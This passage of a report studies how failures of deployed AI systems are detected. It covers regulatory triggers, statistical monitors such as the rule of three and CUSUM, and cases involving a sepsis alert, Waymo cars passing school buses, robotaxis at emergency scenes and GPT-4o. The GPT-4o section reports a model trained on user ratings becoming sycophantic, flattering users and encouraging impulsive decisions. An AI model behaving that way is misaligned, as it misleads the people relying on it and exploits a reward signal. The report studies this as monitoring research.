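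The device manufacturer needs no new submission, because the authorised use already included these patients. The result would be much the same if doctors began using a tool on children that was authorised only for adults. Under the FDA's rules, a device does not gain a new intended use just because the company knows doctors use it that way, but it would if the company promoted that use. In Europe, the manufacturer's periodic safety report should eventually include the older patients, but that is part of the general monitoring duty and does not by itself lead to a new approval.

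The robotaxi company does not need a permit modification either, because the passengers' ages are not among the seven changes that require one. The longer stops would not count as immobilisations unless a person had to get the car moving again. If the company concluded that the stops created an unreasonable risk of crashes, it would have to treat them as a defect, but this duty depends on the company noticing the risk.

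SB 53 requires nothing new from the chatbot's developer, because the model is the same. The European Code lists a change in use as a reason to reassess, but only for systemic risks, which older people's questions about medicines would rarely affect. If the new users were instead thousands of laboratory workers who could act on the model's advice about viruses, the developer might well have to update its report.

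In this case almost no duties apply beyond general monitoring, and in the United States the device manufacturer has little duty to do even that. This matters because the way people use a device can be as dangerous as a fault in it. Babic and colleagues cite Correia and colleagues' study of device reports from 2015 to 2021, which found that user errors and the way people applied AI devices were particularly likely to cause harm. The quarterly report that Babic and colleagues propose would cover this kind of case if the manufacturer knew the patients' ages.

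### Are fixed triggers worth the delay?

Outsiders can check whether a change on California's list has happened, such as a robotaxi running on a Sunday or entering a new city. They can't easily tell whether a frontier developer has substantially modified a model, especially when the developer wrote the definition of "substantially modified". With fixed triggers, companies also know in advance what they will have to do, which addresses the complaint about "material" changes to a safety case.

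But a fixed list treats very different risks alike. Extending service by an hour requires the same kind of application as moving into a new city, while new driving software requires none. Requiring approval can also discourage improvements, because a company may delay a useful change, or combine several into one application, if each means weeks of testing and an uncertain wait. The California DMV accepted a version of this argument when it removed one proposed trigger because it might "unduly delay" changes that would help emergency crews deal with the cars. IMDRF likewise warns that slow reviews can keep important software updates from patients. Neither gives figures for delays or abandoned updates, so the size of the problem is unknown.

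The objection is much stronger against requiring approval than against requiring notice. California still requires a company testing driverless cars to send the state a revised plan before it makes a material change to how emergency crews interact with them, but the company doesn't have to wait for permission. A similar notice for major software releases would take little work and would give investigators a date to compare with later crashes. Deciding which releases were major would raise the same dispute as deciding which changes are "material", though a company could avoid it by sending a short notice of every release.

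Notices of this kind would not help with the passengers and patients over 80. These people can start using a product without any release, application or decision by the maker, so the only way to discover the change is to keep measuring who uses the product and how well it works for them.

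## How quickly can a monitor detect that failures have become more common?

Measured failure rates go up and down by chance, so a monitor has to wait until chance is no longer a likely explanation for a rise. This wait accounts for much of the detection delay, the time between a real worsening and the alarm. The length of the wait depends mainly on how many failures there are to count. Deaths in car crashes are so rare that a small fleet may go years without one, so the statistical analysis has to start from a count of zero.

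### What a clean record can prove

Take n independent trials, such as operations or miles, each with the same probability p of failure. The chance that none of them fails is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest p that is still compatible with a clean record, set that chance to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, which gives p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After n trials without a failure, 3/n is an upper bound on the failure rate with 95% confidence, because any higher rate would have had less than a 5% chance of producing no failures. The probability that the rate is below 3/n may differ from 95%, because it also depends on what was known beforehand.

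Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons for samples of more than 30 patients. A surgeon who has done 100 operations without a disaster can rule out only a risk above 3%. Drug trials have the same limit. Balendran and colleagues note that studies before approval generally have no more than 3,000 participants, so even a trial with no cases of a side-effect can't rule out a risk of 1 in 1,000. A trial of that size therefore can't rule out any side-effect that drug labels call "rare", which means one that occurs in between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 patients.

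In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock applied the same reasoning to automated cars. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that their death rate was no higher, automated cars would have to drive 275 million miles (3 divided by the 2013 rate) without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. If one death occurred, the 3 in the formula would rise to about 4.7 and the required distance to 435 million miles.

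Measuring the death rate takes far longer than showing that it is below a given limit. Kalra and Paddock calculated that self-driving cars would need to drive 8.8 billion miles, with about 96 deaths, to estimate a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles to within 20%. They would need 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of proving that they were 20% safer than human drivers. RAND's commentary *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) concluded that it might be impossible to measure the cars' safety accurately until very many of them were on the roads.

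The distances are much shorter for more common events. Waymo had driven 271 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, and its published data show no crashes involving serious injury or death in three of its cities. The table applies the rule of three to each of those cities.

| City | Million miles | Upper bound (3/n), per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Crashes expected at the human rate |
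|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.04 | 0.15 | 10.1 |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.14 | 0.17 | 3.6 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.35 | 0.22 | 1.9 |

The clean record in Los Angeles is strong evidence that Waymo's cars there beat the benchmark. The record in Austin is barely sufficient evidence of the same. In Atlanta, human drivers would have had a 15% chance of an equally clean record over the same distance, so the record there is still weak evidence. Waymo takes crash severity from police reports and marks a crash as "unknown" when it cannot get a report, so a count of zero could still rise.

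### When the software or the city changes

The rule of three assumes that p stays the same. Lorenzo Strigini, who studies software reliability, described this condition as "assuming invariance in a system and the way it is used" in a mailing-list discussion of Kalra and Paddock's argument (Strigini, 2025, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*). Companies that update their software every few weeks do not meet this condition.

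If a fleet drives 200 million miles on one software version and 75 million on the next, all without a death, the new version's own record supports an upper bound no lower than 4 deaths per 100 million miles, nearly four times the human rate. A version with a rate of 3 deaths per 100 million miles would have about a 10% chance of driving 75 million miles without one. The blog post *how safe is tesla autopilot* (2016) raised this problem when Tesla was about to make radar a primary sensor for its driver-assistance system, because the 130 million miles driven until then might no longer count, for better or worse.

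Discarding all the old evidence seems too strict if engineers have good reason to think the new version is no worse. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, worked out how much of it can be kept. Their Bayesian method combines the road record with what people believed beforehand. Engineers state only a few beliefs, and the method uses the least favourable assumptions consistent with them. If engineers are 90% sure, before road testing, that a car is 100 times safer than human drivers, 69 million miles without a death are enough for 95% confidence that it is at least as safe as human drivers. If they are only 10% sure, they need 476 million such miles.

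Suppose the car has driven those 69 million miles and the company then replaces the software or moves to another city. If the engineers are 99% sure that the change has not made the car less safe, they need another 19 million miles without a death. If they are 80% sure, they need about 170 million, which is more than the original version needed. The requirement is higher because they started with a strong belief that the original version was extremely safe, but have only the weaker belief that the new one is probably no worse. The calculation is sound, but much of the argument now depends on how the engineers arrived at the 99% or the 80%, and a company has an obvious interest in choosing the higher number.

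When failures are more frequent, statisticians can let the failure rate vary instead of assuming that it is constant. *Reliability Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Systems Using Recurrent Events Data* (Hong, Min and colleagues, 2021) models each car's disengagements in California's reports as the miles it drove multiplied by a rate that could change over time. Waymo's 224 disengagements in 2.7 million miles were enough to look for a trend, but a handful of deaths would not be. However, Zhao and colleagues warn that such a trend, though useful for planning tests, should not by itself support a claim about safety.

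### Adding up small excesses

Most monitors have failures to count and need to know whether the rate has gone up. Take a device that normally fails 10 times a month until a fault raises the average to 15. As with the failing diagnostic tool described earlier, one bad month is weak evidence. The cumulative sum test, or CUSUM, combines the evidence from successive months in a running score, S:

S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + x(t) − k)

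Here x(t) is the number of failures in month t, and k is an allowance that the test subtracts every month. The score starts at zero and cannot go below it, so a long run of good months doesn't hide a later fault. When the score reaches a chosen threshold, the monitor raises an alarm.

The best k for this change comes from comparing the two rates. If the counts follow a Poisson distribution, the standard model for independent events, a month with x failures is 1.5^x × e^(−5) times as probable at a rate of 15 as at a rate of 10. Dividing the logarithm of that ratio, x × ln(1.5) − 5, by ln(1.5) gives x − k, where k = 5/ln(1.5), or about 12.3. A month with 13 or more failures is therefore evidence of the fault, and a month with 12 or fewer is evidence against it. In the invented record below, the fault begins in month 5 and the threshold is 10.

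| Month | Failures | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 0 |
| 2 | 8 | 0 |
| 3 | 14 | 1.7 |
| 4 | 9 | 0 |
| 5 | 16 | 3.7 |
| 6 | 13 | 4.4 |
| 7 | 17 | 9.1 |
| 8 | 15 | 11.8 (alarm) |

No single month here is alarming, since even 17 or more failures would happen by chance about once every three years at the old rate. After the fault, the score rises by an average of 15 − 12.3 = 2.7 a month, so it takes 10/2.7 = 3.7 months to reach the threshold. Allowing for random variation, the average delay is a little over four months, and the fault causes about 20 extra failures in that time. Before the fault, the score tends to fall back to zero, and false alarms occur about once in 25 years.

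A simpler rule would raise an alarm in any month with 20 or more failures. It would give false alarms about as rarely as the CUSUM, but would take eight months on average to detect the fault. Halving the CUSUM threshold to 5 would cut the delay to about two and a half months, but would cause a false alarm about every three years. The shorter delay might justify the extra false alarms if checking each one takes an engineer a day, but might not if it means switching off a hospital's software.

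Big changes are quicker to detect. In the earlier example of a chatbot giving dangerous medical advice, the rate rose from 1 to 4 in 10,000 conversations. A developer that graded 10,000 random conversations each month would expect one bad answer a month before the rise and four after it. If the rise were sudden, a CUSUM designed for a rise of that size would need about two months to detect it at a comparable threshold.

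The rarer an event is, the proportionally longer a monitor takes to detect an increase in its rate. If a fleet drives 100 million miles a year at the human rates of 1.09 deaths and 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, and both rates double, a CUSUM of injuries with a comparable threshold would detect the change in less than two months, while a CUSUM of deaths would take almost ten years. This is a good reason to monitor injuries instead, provided that injuries and deaths rise together. They may not, because a fault that causes only rare, violent crashes would barely change the injury count.

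All of this also assumes that use stays constant. If the number of people using the device grows by half, failures rise from 10 to 15 a month even though the device is no less safe. Making k proportional to use corrects for this, but NHTSA can't do that without mileage data.

### Failures that nobody reports

Under-reporting, the share of reportable events that never reach the regulator, has the same effect as making failures rarer. If users report only one failure in ten, the regulator's count rises from 1 to 1.5 a month instead of from 10 to 15. The matching k is 1.23, so the score climbs by only 0.27 a month. It therefore takes about 37 months to reach a threshold of 10 (10 ÷ 0.27), ten times as long as with full reporting.

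False alarms also become about three times rarer, so the regulator can recover some of this time by lowering the threshold to about 7. That restores the original rate of false alarms, but the delay is still around two years. During that delay, the device causes about 120 extra failures, and the regulator receives reports of 12.

A steady reporting share only slows detection, but a changing share can mislead the monitor. If a device has 100 failures a month and users report 10% of them, the monitor receives 10 reports. If failures rise to 150 while the reporting share falls to 6.7%, the monitor still receives 10, and no statistical test on those reports can detect the increase. The share might fall because doctors have got used to a fault, or because a company has become more worried about lawsuits. It can also rise after a news story, which would set off an alarm even though failures had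 not become more common.

To detect a change in the share of failures that get reported, a monitor needs a second count from another source. If hospital records show 100 failures and only 10 of them appear in the regulator's database, the reporting share is about 10%. Repeating the comparison every year would show whether that share was changing.

Comparisons between systems have the same weakness. Waymo's data page cites a government estimate that 32% of injury crashes involving human drivers are not reported to police. If so, the true human rate is 47% higher than the recorded one, a correction about as large as the worsening in the CUSUM example. Waymo applies this correction to its benchmark for injury crashes of any severity, but not to its benchmark for serious injuries, for which it has no comparable adjustment. If some serious crashes also go unreported, the table above slightly understates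 how well Waymo's cars did.

### Looking for an unusual mix of reports

Drug regulators often have thousands of reports but no reliable figure for how many people take each drug. Disproportionality analysis doesn't need that figure, because it compares the share of reports that concern a given problem instead of the failure rate. Suppose that 30 of the 1,000 reports on one glucose monitor concern a frozen screen, compared with 100 of the 10,000 reports on all other glucose monitors. The shares are 3% and 1%, so the ratio is 3. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 2.0 to 4.5, so chance is an unlikely explanation. If the monitor had only 100 reports and 3 of them concerned a frozen screen, the ratio would still be 3, but the interval would run from just under 1 to more than 9.

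A ratio of 3 is a signal worth investigating, but it does not mean that the monitor's screen is three times as likely to freeze. Suppose people used this monitor 10 million times and the others 20 million times. There would then be 3 reports of frozen screens per million uses of this monitor and 5 per million uses of the others. Frozen screens make up a larger share of this monitor's reports only because its users report fewer problems of other kinds.

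The method can also miss a real fault. If another 2,000 users reported expired test strips, frozen screens would drop from 3% of the monitor's reports to 1%, and the signal would disappear even though the screens were no better. A fault that doubled every type of failure would not change each type's share of the reports. Even a true signal needs further work, because a report of harm shows only a possible link with the product, not that the product caused it, as Balendran and colleagues point out about drugs.

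The method is attractive for medical devices mainly because it would work on the FDA's public reports even without exposure figures. It would not detect drift, because drift produces few reports of any type.

### More groups, more false alarms

An average can hide a fault that affects only some people, as at the Toronto hospital where the model got worse mainly for patients with respiratory disease. Monitors therefore often track many subgroups, but each one adds another chance of a false alarm. If a company tests 100 groups every month, and each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, it should expect five false alarms a month when nothing is wrong.

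CUSUM works better, though not perfectly. With 100 separate scores like the one above, each for a group with 10 failures a month, a false alarm would occur about every three months instead of every 25 years. Raising the threshold from 10 to about 21 would bring false alarms back to one every 25 years, but would roughly double the average delay, to between eight and nine months. That increase is modest for monitoring 100 times as many groups, but the calculation assumes that each group has as many failures as the whole had before.

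Failures are usually divided among the groups. If 10 failures a month are spread evenly over ten groups, each group has one. If five extra failures are also spread evenly, each group's count rises from 1 to 1.5, and monitoring any one group is as slow as monitoring the under-reported count. If all five occur in one group, its count rises from 1 to 6, and a score with k = 1.23 and a threshold of 10 would detect the increase in about two months, faster than monitoring the total would. It therefore makes sense to monitor both the total and a short list of groups chosen in advance, such as those with few patients in the original tests.

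### When the right answers come late

Counting a classifier's errors requires labels, the correct answers to check its output against. For a missed cancer, the label may be a diagnosis made months later. If labels arrive after six months on average, a CUSUM that needs four months of data will raise its alarm about ten months after the fault began.

Late labels can also make a failing tool look better than it is. Suppose that half of all missed cases are discovered within three months. If the tool goes from 10 misses a month to 15, then three months after the first worse month ends, the hospital will know of only seven or eight of that month's misses, which looks like an improvement on 10. The hospital can wait until each month's labels are nearly complete, or compare each month's count with the counts it had for earlier months after the same delay. The second method is faster but can mislead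 if doctors start diagnosing missed cases more quickly or more slowly than before.

Some labels are never usable because people act on the output. If a sepsis alert leads doctors to give antibiotics and the patient never develops sepsis, the alert looks like a false alarm in the record, so an alert that saves more lives could appear less accurate.

### Estimating accuracy without labels

Researchers have tried to avoid the wait by estimating a model's accuracy from its inputs and outputs alone. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) describes the usual methods. One of them, importance weighting, recalculates accuracy on old cases with known labels, giving more weight to those that resemble the current inputs. Suppose a tool was right on 95% of images from old scanners and 80% of images from new ones. If new scanners supplied 10% of the images in the original test,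 its overall accuracy was 93.5%. If they now supply half of the images, the estimate falls to 87.5%, without anyone having to label a new image.

This works only for covariate shift, when only the inputs have changed. If a new treatment changes which patients become ill, the old labels are wrong for today's patients, but the estimate doesn't change. According to the paper, researchers have mostly tested such methods under strong assumptions about the cause of the change, while in practice a change in the population and a fault in the data can happen together.

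Other methods use the model's confidence. If a model gives its answers an average probability of 90%, about 90% of them should be right, provided that its probabilities are accurate. They often become inaccurate when the inputs change. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (2026) compared estimates of sensitivity and precision (another name for positive predictive value) with the true figures. In one set of tests on artificially altered images, using the model's confidence without correction gave an average error of 40 percentage points. The best methods in that set, which corrected separately for each class of image, still had an average error of 8.5 points. The diagnostic tool described earlier lost 6 points of sensitivity in a year, so an error of that size could hide the whole decline.

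*Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) found that methods based on average confidence tend to overestimate accuracy after a shift, and that the overestimate is closely related to how much the mix of the model's answers has changed. For example, a radar detector that confidently classified almost everything as empty sky would get a high accuracy estimate, even if it was missing targets. A steady error would matter less because the trend would still be visible, but this error is likely to change just when the monitor needs to be reliable.

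The paper's remedy is to compare the mix of answers with an independent expectation of that mix. If aircraft normally appear in 5% of readings and the detector now reports them in 1%, the estimate falls, no matter how confident the detector is. This would catch the radar fault, but it depends on the 5% still being right. If aircraft or a disease really had become rarer, a model that was working well would appear to be failing.

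Label-free estimates are most useful for deciding where to collect labels first. To check directly whether sensitivity has fallen from 90% to 84%, with an 80% chance of detecting the fall and a 5% risk of a false alarm, a hospital needs the correct diagnosis for about 180 patients who have the disease. To find them, experts would have to re-examine about 1,800 randomly chosen scans if 10% of patients have the disease, or about 9,000 if 2% do.

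## Which signals have warned of trouble first?

The detection delays calculated above assume that someone is already counting the right kind of failure, but the first warning may be a nurse's complaint, a note in a fire station or a video from a school bus. Four cases have enough dated records to show when the first signal appeared, who had it, and how long it took anyone to act.

### The sepsis alert in Michigan

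The University of Michigan's hospital used a model made by Epic Systems to warn staff when a patient seemed to be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In spring 2020, nurses reported that the model was alerting too often. The hospital paused the alerts in April, three to four weeks after it admitted its first Covid-19 patient. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) later reported counts of the model's alerts in four health systems, including Michigan's.

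| Week | Patients in hospital | Alerts per day | Share of patients with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first Covid-19 case | 10,189 | 894 | 9% |
| Of the first case | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| 1 week later | 8,593 | 911 | 11% |
| 2 weeks later | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| 3 weeks later | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| 4 weeks later | 6,475 | 1,478 | 23% |

The number of alerts hardly changed at first because the hospitals had fewer patients after cancelling elective surgery. The share of patients who set off an alert rose sooner, and one week after the first case it was already higher than in any of the previous nine weeks. If Michigan's own figures followed this average, someone tracking the share could have noticed the rise one to two weeks before the pause.

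The increase in alerts does not prove that the model had got worse. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* calls the alerts spurious, and one of its authors chaired the committee that switched the model off. Wong and colleagues, who did not measure accuracy, are more cautious. They point out that the patients who remained in hospital were sicker, so some of the extra alerts may have been correct. The pause was defensible whether or not they were, because staff can respond to only so many alerts and many hospitals had built their sepsis routines around bacterial infections.

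Epic's sepsis model also had an older weakness that no drift alarm would have found, because these alarms detect departures from normal and the model's normal performance was already poor. According to Michigan Medicine's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, researchers tested the model on nearly 40,000 hospitalisations from 2018 and 2019 and got an AUROC of 0.63, against the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported.

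### Waymo and Austin's school buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus when its red lights are flashing and its stop arm, a folding sign on its side, is extended. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars repeatedly stopped or slowed for such buses and then drove on. According to Waymo's chronology in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the fault came from a software release that changed how the cars predict other road users' behavior. Cars wrongly calculated that they were in the bus's way and moved to let it pass.

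| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Mid-September 2025 | Waymo deploys the new release broadly |
| September 22 | Waymo's monitoring picks up the first known case |
| October 17 | NHTSA opens an investigation |
| October 30 | Waymo decides on an urgent fix |
| November 5 to 17 | Waymo installs the fix on all affected cars |
| November 20 | Austin's school district reports 19 violations |
| December 10 | Waymo files a recall covering 3,067 vehicles |
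| November 6, 2026 | NHTSA starts to examine whether the recall worked |

Waymo had the first signal, and its engineers noticed in October that its cars were driving around stopped school buses more often. NHTSA learned of the problem from the press. Its *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) lists one media report, about a car in Atlanta on September 22, and no complaints or manufacturer reports. No car had hit anything, so the federal crash-reporting order did not apply. Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, so NHTSA reasoned that similar incidents had probably happened before the filmed one.

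Austin's school district had much better evidence but didn't know it. Its bus drivers had reported nothing, but the buses carry cameras that film cars passing an extended stop arm. FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times* reported that officials reviewed the video after the news from Atlanta and found the Waymo violations. According to School Transportation News, the cameras record a little over 7,000 illegal passes a year by all drivers, so a few Waymo cars would not have stood out to anyone who wasn't looking for them.

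On November 5 Waymo assured Austin ISD that updates were in place. The district's letter, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), reported five violations after that date, including one in which a student was still in the road. Some may have involved cars that did not yet have the fix, since installation took until November 17. The district asked Waymo to stop driving when children were travelling to and from school. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported that Waymo refused and said its updated cars did better around school buses than human drivers.

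The violations continued in 2026. On January 12 a Waymo car in Austin stopped correctly and prompted a remote assistant, a person who advises the cars from an office, to say whether it had stopped for a school bus with active signals. The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past the bus, as did five other vehicles, according to the preliminary account in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The software fix could not have prevented this violation, because the assistant made the mistake.

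In November 2026 NHTSA said that most of the Waymo school bus incidents it had identified came after the fix, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). That is a good reason to investigate, but it doesn't show that the fix had no effect. Suppose the fix cut violations from 1.5 a week, the district's average, to 0.5. There would still be about 17 violations in the 35 or so school weeks after it, compared with 13 or 14 in the nine weeks before. Waymo says it has had no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026).

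### Driverless cars at emergency scenes

Firefighters were complaining about driverless cars more than four years before NHTSA demanded that developers fix the problem. In handwritten notes on San Francisco Fire Department reports from April 2022, they wrote that the cars were becoming a nuisance. One had long imagined two self-driving cars side by side at a red light, both refusing to move for the fire engine behind them. That June, a crew on its way to a fire at about 4 a.m. encountered a Cruise car and reported a potentially unsafe situation.

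The reports multiplied in 2023 as Cruise and Waymo expanded. One from April, quoted by Mission Local, also includes the line "I believe there are many more incidents that are not being reported." The department filed them as "Unusual Occurrence" reports until June, when it renamed the form "Autonomous Vehicle Incident", according to Mission Local (2023).

On August 7 the fire chief and other city officials told the California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses passenger services, of roughly 50 written reports of interference that year. They had also heard of almost 600 incidents of all kinds since driverless operations began, and thought these were probably a fraction of the total. *Driverless AV Safety and First Responders* (Nicholson, Luttropp et al., 2023) reports that the companies did not disclose their own counts. Three days later the commission approved round-the-clock commercial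 service with no limit on fleet size. The City and County of San Francisco asked for the decision to be suspended, complaining that the commission had approved the service despite acknowledging the interference.

Fifty-odd near misses and obstructions had not stopped the expansion. Then, on August 17, a Cruise car collided with a fire truck that was on its way to an emergency. The next day the DMV asked Cruise to halve its fleet, citing this and other incidents, according to slides from the county's transportation authority (SFCTA, 2023).

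On September 19, 2023, Representatives Nancy Pelosi and Kevin Mullin wrote to NHTSA about the 50 reports and urged it to collect data on interference with emergency crews (Office of Rep. Kevin Mullin, 2023). NHTSA's crash order still does not require such data. By October the city was sending the companies the locations of active fires, though the SFCTA thought it was too early to tell whether this helped.

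On July 8, 2026, NHTSA (2026) told developers in a letter that it had identified "a clear pattern" of driverless cars entering emergency scenes and blocking ambulances and firefighters over the past several months. The agency said such scenes are not rare "edge cases" and called for meetings by the end of the month. It named no companies or incidents (Claims Journal, *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says*, 2026). The agency aims to finish its planned performance requirements for automated cars by the end of President Trump's term (Claims Journal, *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push*, 2026).

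The firefighters' notes described a kind of situation that robotaxis handled badly and were still handling badly four years later. The notes did not predict a particular defect, since by 2026 Cruise had stopped running robotaxis and Waymo's software had changed many times.

### The testers who thought GPT-4o felt wrong

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o on April 24, 2025 and finished the next day. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. By Sunday, April 27, the company knew something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

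The first signal came before release. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that some expert testers had said the new model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. But the automated tests looked good, as did an A/B test that gave the new version to a small number of users. OpenAI released the update and later called that the wrong decision. Simon Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, thought the biggest mistake was trusting the tests over the testers' impressions.

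The A/B test was a poor check for sycophancy because it included users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The update had introduced a reward signal, a score that training pushes the model to increase, based on those same ratings. People often like agreeable answers, so a model trained partly on their ratings could be sycophantic and still score well on the test. OpenAI's release checks included no test for sycophancy, although its staff had discussed the risk for some time.

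It is less clear that the testers' doubts should have stopped the release. Some were concerned about tone and style, but nobody had explicitly identified sycophancy. OpenAI had made five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness since the previous May, and it does not say how often testers had felt uneasy about updates that turned out fine. If they usually did, their unease was weak evidence. The company has since promised to block releases over behaviour problems even when the evidence is only qualitative.

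### What four known failures can show

| Case | First known signal | Who had it | First action by someone who could restrict the system | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis alert | More alerts per patient, spring 2020 | The hospital and its nurses | Hospital pauses alerts, April 2020 | Probably one to three weeks |
| School buses | A car passes a bus, September 22, 2025 | Waymo | Waymo starts installing a fix, November 5 | 6 weeks |
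| Emergency scenes | Fire crews' notes, April 2022 | San Francisco's firefighters | DMV asks Cruise to halve its fleet, August 2023 | 16 months |
| GPT-4o | Testers' doubts, before April 24, 2025 | OpenAI | OpenAI changes the model's instructions, April 27 | At least 3 days |

The response was quickest where the people who saw the signal worked for an organisation that could switch the system off. San Francisco's firefighters had no power to restrict the cars and depended on state and federal regulators to act. This is a plausible explanation for their long wait, but four cases can't establish it, and a hospital can pause an alert far more easily than a state can restrict an industry.

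All four cases are included here because the trouble came to light. They show that a usable signal existed on a certain date, and where it was held up. They can't show how often such signals are false, because nobody writes up a tester's hunch that came to nothing. They also can't show how many failures produce no signal. In the school bus case, for example, Austin documented about 20 violations and Atlanta six, while Los Angeles told Education Week (2026) that it had no documented incidents and other districts did not reply. Waymo's cars may have behaved better in Los Angeles, or nobody there may have had both the video and a reason to look through it.

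### Seven kinds of signal

The published accounts don't include false-alarm rates, so the third column of the table below is a judgment based on the four cases and the studies described after the table.

| Signal | How early it comes | How often it misleads | Who usually has it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift in inputs | Before errors, if the monitor watches the right input | Often, since many shifts do no harm | The hospital or company running the system |
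| Shift in outputs | Days or weeks after a change | Fairly often, since outputs should change when the world does | The hospital or company running the system |
| Overrides and staff's doubts | From first use, or before release | Varies with trust and workload | Nurses, test drivers, testers |
| Near misses | Before harm, if somebody records them | Sometimes, if another safeguard would have prevented the harm | The operator, and bystanders with cameras |
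| Complaints | Within days for a product with millions of users, much later for others | Often, because they follow publicity and miss faults that users like | The company |
| Outsiders' reports | Once the fault is visible in public | Seldom about the event, often about how common it is | Schools, fire crews, journalists |
| Confirmed harm | Last | Seldom, though small numbers hide trends | Hospitals, police, regulators |

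Overrides include the disengagements in California's old reports. These were informative about a single company but depended on the instructions it gave its drivers. The classifiers that frontier model developers run on conversations mostly monitor inputs and outputs.

In *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024) used Covid-19 as a natural experiment, testing three methods for detecting changes in a model's inputs on chest X-rays from before and after the disease appeared. They concluded that tracking a model's performance is not a good way to detect such changes. Detection depended heavily on the number of images and on which patients they came from, so a small clinic might detect a change late or not at all.

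In *Scalable Drift Monitoring in Medical Imaging AI*, Merkow, Dorfner and colleagues (2024) combined several kinds of data, including the images and the model's outputs, into one measure of drift. On data from Massachusetts General Hospital during the pandemic, large shifts in this measure coincided with changes in the model's performance. They describe the measure as an early warning, not a prediction that performance will fall. A pandemic is an easy test because the change is huge and everyone knows when it began. Conditions at the Toronto hospitals described earlier, where some changes did harm and others did not, were closer to ordinary.

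An input alarm therefore justifies checking a sample of cases, but it is a poor reason to switch off a useful tool. Outputs are closer to harm than inputs are. In Michigan, for example, the rising share of patients with alerts burdened nurses whether or not the alerts were correct.

### Do near misses predict crashes?

In ordinary driving, near crashes have been a fairly good signal of crash risk. *Near Crashes as Crash Surrogate for Naturalistic Driving Studies* (Guo, Klauer and colleagues, 2010) used data from 100 cars fitted with cameras and sensors for about a year, which recorded 69 crashes and 761 near crashes. The frequencies of the two were strongly related, and near crashes gave much more precise estimates of what makes driving dangerous. But they tended to understate the danger, so they were better for finding a risk factor than for measuring its effect.

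Hard braking and sharp turns are easier to record than near crashes, because a sensor can detect them without anyone watching a video. Simons-Morton and colleagues (2012) followed 42 newly licensed teenagers in Virginia for 18 months. A driver's rate of these events predicted whether they would have a crash or near crash in the following month with an AUROC of 0.76, which is useful but far from certain. But most of the outcomes were near crashes, so the study is weaker evidence about crashes themselves.

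Other researchers have looked at places instead of drivers. A traffic conflict occurs when two road users would collide unless one of them brakes or swerves. Glauz, Bauer and Migletz reported in 1985 that counts of certain conflicts at junctions predicted average accident rates nearly as accurately as past accidents did. In *From Lagging to Leading* (2026), Google researchers found that stretches of road with more hard braking had more crashes. They recorded hard braking on 18 times as many stretches as had a reported crash, so braking data can give some information about roads with no reported crashes.

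These studies show which drivers and roads are more dangerous, but a regulator of automated cars wants to know whether a fleet becomes more dangerous after a software update. A new version might brake harder because it detects pedestrians sooner, or more gently because it detects them too late. Comparing California's new monthly reports on hard braking with each company's later crashes could help to test whether the two are linked.

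### When a near miss has a different cause

Near misses and serious accidents can have different causes, in which case reducing one may not reduce the other. The standard example is the 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery, which killed 15 people. An independent panel led by former secretary of state James Baker found that BP had taken its improving record on workers' injuries as a sign that its industrial processes were safe. But the number of slips and falls is of little use in predicting whether a tower will overflow with fuel. A robotaxi company could make the same mistake if it took a drop in minor scrapes as a sign that serious crashes were less likely.

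Waymo's recall report contains a version of this objection. According to the report, the sensors and software for detecting and avoiding pedestrians "remained fully functional" even though the cars drove past stopped buses. If so, a car that illegally passes a bus is still unlikely to hit a child, because a second safeguard would also have to fail.

The usual argument for using near misses as warnings is that they are informative when they share most of their causes with accidents, and that investigators can check whether they do. Guo and colleagues found no evidence that crashes and near crashes in their data had different causal mechanisms. Wright and van der Schaaf (2004) compared accidents and near misses on British railways and found qualified support for the idea that both have the same causes.

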